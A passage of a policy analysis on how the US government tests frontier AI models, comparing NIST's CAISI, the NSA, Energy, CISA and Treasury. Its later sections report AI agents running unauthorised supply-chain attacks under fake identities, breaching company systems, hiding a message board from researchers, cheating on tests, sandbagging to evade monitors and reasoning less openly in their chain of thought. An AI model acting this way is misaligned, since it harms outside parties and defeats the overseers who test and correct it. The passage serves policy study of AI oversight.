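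The *Washington Post* gave another explanation, reporting that Burns had been asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Khanna's letter says Burns was ousted four days into the job. The accounts differ on whether he had formally started, and Commerce gave no specific reason for changing its mind. The *Post*'s explanation is plausible because the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time. But Burns's work for Anthropic can't have been hard to discover, so somebody in the government had presumably considered it acceptable.

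Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, however, the department had presented him as the scientific leader who would keep America ahead in evaluating frontier models, and had not said the appointment was temporary. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out too. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

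Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also became acting director of the centre within a month of taking office at NIST on June 30. Commerce said in July that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but no appointment had been reported by early December.

### Competence, independence and politics

CAISI has published competent work for an organisation of its size. It discloses its methods and the main weaknesses of its results, and it tested Kimi K3 within a week of release. It has also reported findings unfavourable to American companies, such as DeepSeek's lower costs. Frequent changes in leadership don't seem to have stopped the technical work, since the GLM-5.3 assessment came out while Raman was only acting director.

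CAISI's independence from American developers is harder to judge, because the public cannot see how it treats them. It needs their consent to test unreleased models, and its mission includes promoting their products. In June Anthropic promised the government computing power and staff for testing. These arrangements may make the tests better, but they give CAISI reasons to avoid a public dispute with a company. If CAISI published a short summary of each test of an American model after the model's release, outsiders could see whether it reports problems in American models as readily as in Chinese ones.

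CAISI's clearer weakness is that political officials control it. Officials halted its reports with an instruction they never published, and Commerce chose a director and replaced them within days. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law. That would make it harder to abolish, but a president could still block its reports or replace its director unless the law also required publication and protected the director.

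## Should a civilian institute or the security agencies lead?

The officials who wanted to move model testing out of the Commerce Department in spring 2026 had a serious argument, because no civilian tester knows as much about hacking as the NSA, and few people outside the Energy Department's laboratories are allowed to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons. But the NSA is not an obvious choice to test models on biology, and some companies and foreign governments have reasons to be wary of it. In the most promising designs, the security agencies run classified tests while a civilian body deals with developers and publishes what it safely can.

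### The case for the security agencies

A tester who doesn't know what the best attackers can do may underrate a dangerous model. Suppose a model finds a way into a widely used router that the NSA thought only its own hackers knew. An NSA tester would see the significance at once, but a civilian might just record that the model completed the task. This argument became more urgent with Anthropic's Mythos, which found more than 10,000 flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not civilian standards bodies, must evaluate such models before release.

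Secure facilities are another advantage of the security agencies. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details and threat data could become a target. An agency used to defending against foreign spies is probably better prepared than a small office at NIST to guard an unreleased model.

Some test results are also too dangerous to publish, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help others repeat it. Early secret testing gives the government time to act on these results. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House science adviser, says the chance to strengthen federal systems and critical infrastructure before a model is released is a significant strategic advantage (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*).

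### The case for a civilian institute

Because testing is voluntary, companies will give fewer models to a tester they distrust. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes CAISI's staff as a trusted resource for leading developers. This is useful evidence because Budd is a Republican who also praises the NSA. A court found that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, so a developer might hesitate to give the NSA an unreleased model. Despite the dispute, the NSA obtained exceptions and was using versions of Mythos by August.

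A civilian tester can also explain a bad result to the people who have to fix it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that a model's own developers may not learn its classified score if they lack security clearances. Developers who know only that the model failed will struggle to correct it. If the test is unclassified, the institute can give them the full record the same day.

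Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems. Close allies already rely on American intelligence and may accept its word, but a ministry in Brazil or India has less reason to. If the testing methods were public, the ministry could repeat the test itself. Will LaRivee, another contributor to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, thinks common benchmarks are among the few forms of international cooperation still plausible under current leaders. Classified benchmarks are hard to share with other countries.

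A civilian institute can also hire biologists, chemists and people who study how AI systems behave when nobody is attacking them, but it needs instructions to put their expertise to use. When the Trump administration reorganised CAISI in 2025, it kept the centre in NIST but dropped several subjects from its mission.

### What the NSA and the military can test

The NSA can compare a model's attacks with foreign hackers' techniques and test those attacks on copies of classified networks. Its AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, promises a "hacker mindset". But NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the center's mission as securing the AI used in national security systems and the defence industry. Protecting a model from thieves and saboteurs is a different job from measuring how well it attacks others, though the two require some of the same skills.

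In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", but he did not disclose whether any developer had provided an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare the NSA's testing record with CAISI's. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could make the new tests harder to coordinate.

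The June executive order lets developers decline to share a model early, but they cannot opt out of having it assessed. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Without a developer's help, however, the NSA can test only models it can buy or download, so a company that refuses early access can keep the NSA from examining its model until launch.

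Elsewhere in the Defense Department, testers mostly ask whether a model is good enough for military use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department needs standard benchmarks to test whether models are reliable, safe and useful in its operations. Axios reports that Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, is testing different levels of human oversight and has ruled out fully autonomous deployment.

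Military testing units can try a model on real military data and missions, which no civilian laboratory can do. Their results are of little help in deciding whether the public should have the model. A model might pass a military test because it reliably carries out the cyberattacks a commander orders, and that same reliability would make it dangerous in a criminal's hands.

### What the nuclear laboratories can test

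Energy Department scientists may use "restricted data", the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons, when they check a model's answers. The White House memorandum of October 2024 also told the department to consider what the law on restricted data required after each test. A model might piece together a secret from public sources, and its answers would then need protection.

The same memorandum included plans for systems to move companies' models quickly and securely into Energy's facilities for automated and human-led testing. It also included a plan for a pilot project on classified chemical and biological testing. That makes Energy the security agency best suited to cover more than one kind of weapon.

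Its laboratories also have testbeds for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien propose using these testbeds to develop AI defences. Testers could also use them to find out whether a model's attack would damage a generator or only crash a control screen.

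The Department of Energy is limited partly by its focus on nuclear weapons. It may be excellent at judging a chatbot's nuclear answers, but a terrorist who knew how to build a bomb would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so this may be one of the less likely ways for a chatbot to cause a disaster. Secret biological tests also carry a diplomatic risk. The 2024 memorandum asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons, and a foreign government would find such assurances easier to believe if it could see some of the methods.

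### CISA after the cuts

CISA works with the organizations that would have to withstand an attack, so it is well placed to know which old programs a water utility still runs and how long a county hospital takes to install a patch. Its staff could judge how serious it is when a model exploits a particular flaw, which cannot be determined from a benchmark score.

CISA has far fewer staff than it had in 2024. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have been fired or quit since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Industry leaders and state and local officials told one senator that the agency had become less responsive. The Brennan Center says the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. As of August, the agency had not had a confirmed director since the Biden administration.

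These cuts had little to do with AI. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

The administration's budget for fiscal year 2027 then proposed cutting the agency again. One budget document shows a cut of $707 million, while another shows $361 million. CyberScoop (2026) suggests that the documents may use different starting points, because Congress had not yet passed the department's 2026 funding. Axios put the jobs at risk at up to 766 full-time employees, and a letter from House Democrats put them at nearly 900 positions.

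CISA has been trying to rebuild. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire 300 people, fewer than a third of the number who had left. By September, roughly 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance, and Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In October, the agency began a yearlong review of its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). These priorities suit its work with utilities and local governments better than they suit building an AI laboratory.

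### Why Treasury got a leading part

Treasury is the most unexpected of the three agencies that designed the classified benchmark, and its involvement began with the banks. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about Mythos (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026). Financial institutions had warned that advanced models could threaten the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives could not handle all the transactions if it failed (Mueller, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, 2026).

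Republican congressman Michael McCaul asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin why CISA was not running the new clearinghouse for software flaws. Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI involved "financial gain", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). This only partly answers the question, because criminals also attack hospitals and city governments for money, and CISA is as responsible as anyone for protecting those victims.

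Personal influence probably explains more. Bessent was impatient with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and took what Cai and colleagues call an "outsize role" in drafting the order. A source told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as a "sober actor". Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safeguards to him, even though he did not directly oversee AI testing.

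Treasury can bring bank executives together and judge what an attack on payments would cost. The Brennan Center doubts that Treasury has the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks generally. Sara Ann Brackett, in the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, calls Treasury's leadership of the clearinghouse "puzzling". NIST already runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose backlog is historically high, and CISA has duplicated part of that work. An influential Treasury secretary may get results even with so many agencies involved, but his successor may not have the same interest or access to the president.

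### Does the NSA want every flaw fixed?

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If a test reveals a flaw in software that both Americans and Chinese officials use, the agency has reasons both to report it and to keep it secret. According to Defense One, the *New York Times* reported in August that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Jen Roberts, in the Atlantic Council collection, thinks the intelligence the NSA will gain from testing models will help with both attack and defence.

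Defenders of the agency can fairly reply that people who break into networks make better testers. The two aims also overlap, because an agency that knows what models can do can better warn others.

The US government also set up an interagency process in the 2010s to decide which flaws to disclose. It was designed to review flaws one at a time, but a model like Mythos finds thousands. A full-time panel that spent one hour on each of 10,000 flaws would need about five years. A workable rule would have to be simpler. For example, testers could tell the software's maker about every flaw they find during a pre-release test, unless a senior official outside the NSA approved an exception within a few days.

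Under this arrangement, the NSA would still be a customer of the companies it judges. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute in June, so its work can suffer when the government restricts a model. Its reliance on these models could make it too lenient about a useful one, or too willing to restrict one to a few trusted users. Giving another office the final say on coverage would reduce both risks while still letting the NSA's hackers take part in the test.

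### Can outsiders correct a secret test?

Hickok accepts that there are reasons to classify the benchmark, but complains that the order does nothing to balance the secrecy. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Steven Tiell, in the Atlantic Council collection, adds that hospitals, utilities and state governments will have to act on assessments they cannot check.

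Competent reviewers can still scrutinize secret tests. Congress could have auditors with security clearances examine the benchmark, repeat some of the tests and report publicly, without describing any attacks, on whether the NSA applied its threshold consistently.

CAISI's work also suggests that officials can keep the tasks secret and still publish the results. Two of the benchmarks it used on DeepSeek's model are not public, but it released the scores. A score gives readers some idea of the danger, and it is more useful when several models have been given the same secret tasks. Publishing a detailed breakdown for an unreleased model would be riskier, since it might show attackers which skills to look for. The government could wait to publish the breakdown until the developer had added safeguards or software makers had fixed the flaws in their products.

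### Who is responsible for biology and loss of control?

Uren supports a large role for the intelligence agencies but argues that they should not have sole charge of model assessment, because biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's speciality. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the definition of a covered model to include biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological dangers, as well as the ability to speed up AI research without human help. His colleague Joe O'Brien points out that companies use their strongest models internally long before selling them, and may never release some. Testing shortly before release would come too late for the models already in internal use and would miss the unreleased ones altogether.

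The narrow focus on hacking is reasonable because hacking is easier to test than biology and the danger is already visible. Greig reports that in August federal agencies warned of an "active threat" to critical infrastructure from hackers using AI-generated attack scripts. Nitansha Bansal, in the Atlantic Council collection, thinks the administration was right to start with hacking. CAISI's testing agreements with developers also cover biology.

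Responsibility for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it, is less clearly assigned. The 2024 memorandum required the Commerce institute to test for it, but CAISI's 2025 mission list does not mention it. The NSA defines its field broadly, as protecting AI from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", but then describes attacks, thefts and damage by outsiders. Either organisation could take on loss of control, so each could reasonably assume that the other was responsible for it.

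### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, a civilian institute runs every test, with outside specialists as advisers. Another design, close to what Cairncross proposed, puts a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. That idea may have gained a powerful supporter in October, when the director, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

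Testing currently runs on two tracks. The June order covers hacking, and CAISI's agreements cover a wider range of risks. DeBlanc-Knowles warns that companies may not know which agency to work with on which issues. The 2024 memorandum offered a more orderly hybrid, in which the Commerce Department's institute coordinated and the NSA and the Energy Department did the classified work.

The table shows how each design would handle a hypothetical new model whose developer cooperates. The model can plan an attack on a hospital's network and also help a novice work out why a virus will not grow.

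| Design | Hacking test | Biology test | What the developer and the public learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian institute alone | Open methods and private tasks; may miss techniques known only to the NSA | The institute's biologists and outside advisers, without classified threat information | The developer gets a full explanation; the public can get a summary |
| Intelligence-run centre | NSA specialists with classified targets | Borrowed experts, if the centre asks for them | The developer may get only a partial explanation; the public probably gets nothing |
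| Current two tracks | Classified test under the June order, and possibly a second one by CAISI | CAISI, under its own agreement | Possibly two separate reports to the developer; no duty to tell the public |
| Civilian coordinator with classified testers | The institute and the NSA | The institute, with classified work at Energy | One set of findings for the developer; publication only if officials add a duty to publish |

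The two dangers need different remedies. If hospitals get the model a month early, they can use it to find and fix their own software flaws. A month's delay does much less about the virus, because people's vulnerability to it can't be fixed the way software can. The developer would need stronger safeguards, or would have to limit the biological help to vetted scientists. An office that looked only at hacking might conclude that a short delay was enough.

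A finding from one test can also matter to another. Suppose the NSA finds that disguising a request gets it past the model's hacking safeguards, and the same method gets past its biology safeguards. If the NSA classifies the method and the biology team works separately, that team may approve safeguards that the NSA already knows how to defeat. A coordinator with staff who hold security clearances could have both teams try the method the same day.

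This is a strong reason to prefer the coordinated hybrid, but the version in the 2024 memorandum would need changes. It gave agencies 30 days after finishing a test to share the results, which is the same length as the entire period of government access under the 2026 order. Agencies would now have to share urgent findings within a day or two. The memorandum also required reports to the president, but not to the public. A civilian coordinator couldn't be relied on to publish findings if officials could privately instruct it to stay silent, as they reportedly did with CAISI in June.

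### What divides the two camps

People who favour the security agencies tend to assume that little can be published safely. Officials could check this assumption by removing the attack details from the results of a few finished tests and asking independent specialists with security clearances whether the remaining summaries would help an attacker. If most of the summaries would not, the case for keeping whole results secret would be much weaker.

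Opinions about the most serious risk are harder to reconcile. Someone who expects the worst harm over the next two years to come from hacked banks and power stations has good reason to want the NSA to lead. But people more worried about an engineered pandemic, or a system that escapes its operators, would be reluctant to let a hacking threshold decide which models get attention. Kit Conklin, also in the Atlantic Council collection, thinks the June order struck the right balance "at least for now". That qualification matters because the next model could change the ranking of risks.

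The experts needed for a thorough test work in many places, including the companies themselves, although both camps claim to have them. The NSA's hackers would still lack expertise in virology if the programme moved there, and civilian staff would still lack access to classified attacks if it stayed at NIST. Rosen and O'Brien recommend a reserve of specialists who already have clearances and can join the government in an emergency. Either camp could adopt this now. It would be particularly useful for a 30-day test, because a biologist who applied for clearance on the first day might well not receive it until after the model was on sale.

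## What can a government test before release find, and what can it miss?

Even a well-chosen team of specialists may have only a few weeks to test a new model. Britain's AI Security Institute has published some of the most detailed results of such tests. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attempted full, unauthorised attacks on outside software projects in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release but published the study 25 days after the release.

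### How the institute tested GPT-6 Astra

The institute tested whether a model working on a hacking exercise would attack people who had nothing to do with it. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write 100 scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had to break into a practice network. Its instructions listed the parts it could attack. In each scenario, its earlier attempts had failed, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each time.

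Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the network, the internet and anyone GPT-6 Astra tried to contact, so none of this touched a real network. The researchers used a version of Petri, an open-source testing tool from 2025. AI judges graded the runs, and people checked the judges' work.

In a typical attack, GPT-6 Astra worked out that a program on the target network came from a public software project. It wrote malicious code for that project, then invented an identity and tried to persuade the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the exact rates, which count only runs in which the model tried to deliver the code. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver such code, though the institute ran it on fewer scenarios.

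These rates are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour. In the ten scenarios that had provoked it most often in early tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted a full attack in 26 of 50 runs. The rate in the other 90 was still about 27% when every scenario counted equally, so those ten do not explain the overall result.

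In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the researchers also switched off OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. The filters would probably have blocked much of what it attempted. The study is therefore better evidence about the model than about the product with its filters on, but it also shows how much the product's safety depends on the filters working.

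Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, full attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell to 4 of 49 runs. Without that sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It got only an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated the message as permission. Such messages are standard in tests of AI agents, so other testers may also be giving approval by accident.

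### Why OpenAI's own tests pointed the other way

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, says the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it more reliably acts as its developer intends. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

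Both results can be right, because ordinary programming rarely gives a model a reason to attack strangers, while the institute's scenarios combined a hard task with a forbidden way to finish it. Officials who saw only the company's average would have had little reason to expect what the institute found. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the document to warn that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable across settings.

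### What the tests show about hacking skill

Tests of ability give clearer answers when the model succeeds. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on the institute's expert-level tasks 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The important finding for a government was that a second company had a model with the skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos.

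The AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, Zero Energy, imitates a company's systems and has no deliberately planted way in. The network's design also went through a security review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

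With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the 95% confidence interval puts the true success rate above about 73%. That range applies only to the test conditions, which favoured the attacker. No security team was watching, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company would be harder to attack, but if other attempts cost nearly as little as the fastest one, a criminal with the same model and no safeguards could afford to fail many times.

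### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

When a model fails a test, the tester may not have tried hard enough to bring out its ability. In the GPT-6 Astra study, runs often stalled while the model tried to open an account on a simulated website, and some ended at that step because the budget ran out, so Souly and colleagues treat their attack rates as lower bounds. More access can also uncover hidden ability, as in the white-box experiments that Charnock and colleagues cited in 2026.

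Scores can also be too high. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes hacking tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic used shortcuts or prohibited actions instead of the intended solution. Claude Mythos Preview tried this least, in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 most, in 14.1% (67 of 475). Counting those runs as successes overstates the skill the task was meant to measure, but discarding them may understate what a model could do in a real attack, because real attackers also look for shortcuts.

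A model may also recognise that it is in a test. This may have made GPT-6 Astra behave worse than it would in real use, although people usually worry that a model will behave better. It sometimes cited genuine mistakes in the simulation as a reason why attacking was acceptable. It discussed doubts about whether the situation was real more often than the earlier models did, and the institute cannot tell how much of the increase in attacks these doubts explain.

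The model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, though. It once claimed that a 64-character string was fake because it had only 63 characters. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. In every case it broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not it believed the targets existed.

Deliberate underperformance would be more serious for a government that relies on a score. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without them noticing. OpenAI has not reported that the model does this without being pushed. But it also found the model less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the British researchers read to understand its decisions. The chain of thought may therefore become less useful as evidence at the same time that testers come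 to depend on it.

A short access period, like the single week that Charnock and colleagues report for two Anthropic models, makes all these errors harder to correct. In the British study, the researchers had time to improve their test after an early version, with a less convincing simulation, produced the results used in OpenAI's system card. They gave the simulating model tools to avoid common errors and more chances to go back and correct mistakes, and they found better ways to detect when GPT-6 Astra said it suspected a simulation. A team that had to finish within a week would probably have had only the early version.

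The product can also change after the test. In its system card, OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched. On September 29, the company added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. An agent that works all day has many more opportunities to exceed its instructions than a chatbot that answers one question. Adding one sentence to the instructions cut the attack rate from 52% to 8% in the scenarios where the institute tried it, so a developer that removed a similar sentence after a test could make the result badly out of date.

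### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing breached the company's internal systems and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents had also built their own message board, which researchers discovered only later. Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had got out of their test environments. On August 4, two outside testing organisations, including the British institute, disclosed more cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

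The AI Security Institute was comparing two practice networks, using seven models in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert and have found no real-world harm.

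Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These numbers don't give precise rates for each model, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The institute accepts part of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. Poor instructions do not fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where the agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

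A government body discovered the British incident through its own security monitoring, and GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt to make the developers' products look powerful, but this evidence makes that hard to believe of the British case.

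By then, outside customers had had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for weeks. The institute had never seen models show autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It evidently did not know of any test before release that had revealed this tendency. It found the problem by testing again, on a task that happened to be very hard.

### Is release the right moment to test?

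Testing shortly before release lets the tester examine nearly the same model that the public will use. Earlier versions may change completely, and developers abandon some of them, so a small government team testing those versions could waste months on models that nobody would ever use.

But the Hugging Face incident happened during a company's own testing, before the question of releasing those agents to customers arose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* acknowledges that a model with advanced hacking skills could take harmful unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release. The dates for GPT-6 Astra show how late a federal test could come.

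| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face. The company then pauses some frontier training, including part of GPT-6 Astra's, for two weeks |
| August 4 | Earliest start for a 30-day government test, if trusted partners had received the model on the same day as the public |
| August 7 | OpenAI says that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in the model |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases the model, which it now rates as critical |
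| September 28 | The British institute publishes its study |
| September 29 | OpenAI describes the always-on agents that run on the model |

Joe O'Brien warns that companies use their strongest models long before selling them. Staff may give such a model access to valuable code and computers while outsiders know very little about it. This is a practical problem. For almost four weeks after its August 7 statement, OpenAI held a model that it suspected of having exceptional hacking skills and that the public could not use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

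OpenAI has since added its own checks at this stage. The system card describes encrypted copies of the model, an alignment test the model must pass before internal use, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop its work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, because the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

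A government could test at the same point, just before a developer lets most of its staff use a model as an agent. It would not have to examine every version produced in training, and it would still test the model before the model had wide access to the company's systems. Developers could reasonably object that the government would learn about products months before competitors did, and that a leak could be expensive. This objection is weaker when the developer suspects that the model has critical hacking skills.

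### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the day the British study came out, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

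The British institute had found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra, which attacked out-of-scope targets more often than the model before it. OpenAI put Astra on sale anyway, with filters and monitoring. The institute could tell OpenAI and the public what it had found but could not make the company wait. OpenAI controlled the launch, so its own testers' results could stop it without a new law or negotiation with a government.

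This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release for safety, but weaker evidence that developers in general will. OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and another company could set a lower one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives investors a stake in when models launch.

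A company that shelves a product may also still use the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships to users. An outside tester who sees only models about to be released would not have a chance to check safety inside the company.

### What a hacking threshold leaves out

Under Executive Order 14409, a model counts as covered if its hacking ability exceeds the NSA's secret threshold. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults concerned how it behaved rather than how well it could hack. A hacking benchmark measures whether a model can break into a network, but not whether it stays within the network it has permission to attack or truthfully reports what it did.

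The difference could affect which model deserves the most attention. A model with moderate hacking skill that often ignores its limits may do more damage in ordinary office work than a highly skilled one that reliably follows instructions. The more skilled model would still be more useful to a criminal who got past its safeguards. An agency that ranked the two by hacking score alone would identify the higher risk of criminal misuse but miss the higher risk in office work.

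The threshold also leaves out biology, where AI is advancing too. Axios' August list of worrying developments includes Stanford researchers' use of AI to create a synthetic virus. The researchers had not lost control of anything, and such work may lead to useful medicine.

### How testing could catch more

Tests for the kind of behaviour the British institute studied would be relatively easy to repeat. The scenarios are simulated, so a tester can safely run them again whenever a developer changes a model or sells it in a new form. Developers might train their models on scenarios they had already seen, but the institute's method would help with this because an AI model can write new ones from the same general instructions. The new scenarios would still target one narrow type of misbehaviour, and Souly and colleagues think it very unlikely that they have found every relevant type.

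Testers can learn from incident reports what else to look for. The institute disclosed its July incident a week after discovering it. It based its September test, which could compare three models, on that incident and similar misbehaviour by agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers would have had far less to work from if the companies had not disclosed their incidents. A government that wanted reports from every developer would have to protect details that could help attackers. It should probably ask about near misses too, since the attack in the British case failed only because one maintainer was careful.

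Internal use is harder to cover, because officials would need to know that a model exists. The reports that President Biden required from 2024 included training plans, but President Trump cancelled that requirement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Officials could read these documents without taking possession of the model, then ask to test the few models that worried them. A developer's document can leave out problems the developer hasn't noticed, so it could guide testing but not replace it.

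Testers could also spend longer with a model. In November, OpenAI began letting staff from four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work as "embedded" assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for a secure workplace on the company's premises, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. With similar access, government testers could follow a model through training, internal use and launch, rather than having to learn it from scratch in the last 30 days before release. They would also be more likely to notice if the released version differed from the one they had tested.

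Tighter security will make some of this testing less realistic. The British institute gave models internet access during tests because human attackers have it, but it is now restricting that access and adding live monitoring. If the restrictions go too far, a model may fail a task that it could complete outside the test. Testers can limit this error by copying the websites and tools a model needs into a closed network, but a tester with a week's access to the model does not have time to build a convincing copy.

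## Should the government test models itself or oversee private auditors?

The outside assessors who started work at OpenAI in November belong to private research organisations. The Trump administration wants other developers to bring in private auditors too. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, six companies agreed to have an outsider check their safety controls. The government has no role in choosing the auditors or reading their reports. Private auditors could cover far more than a small federal office. But aviation and accounting, which have relied on private checkers for decades, both had disasters when public oversight was too weak to catch the checkers' failures.

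### What the six companies signed

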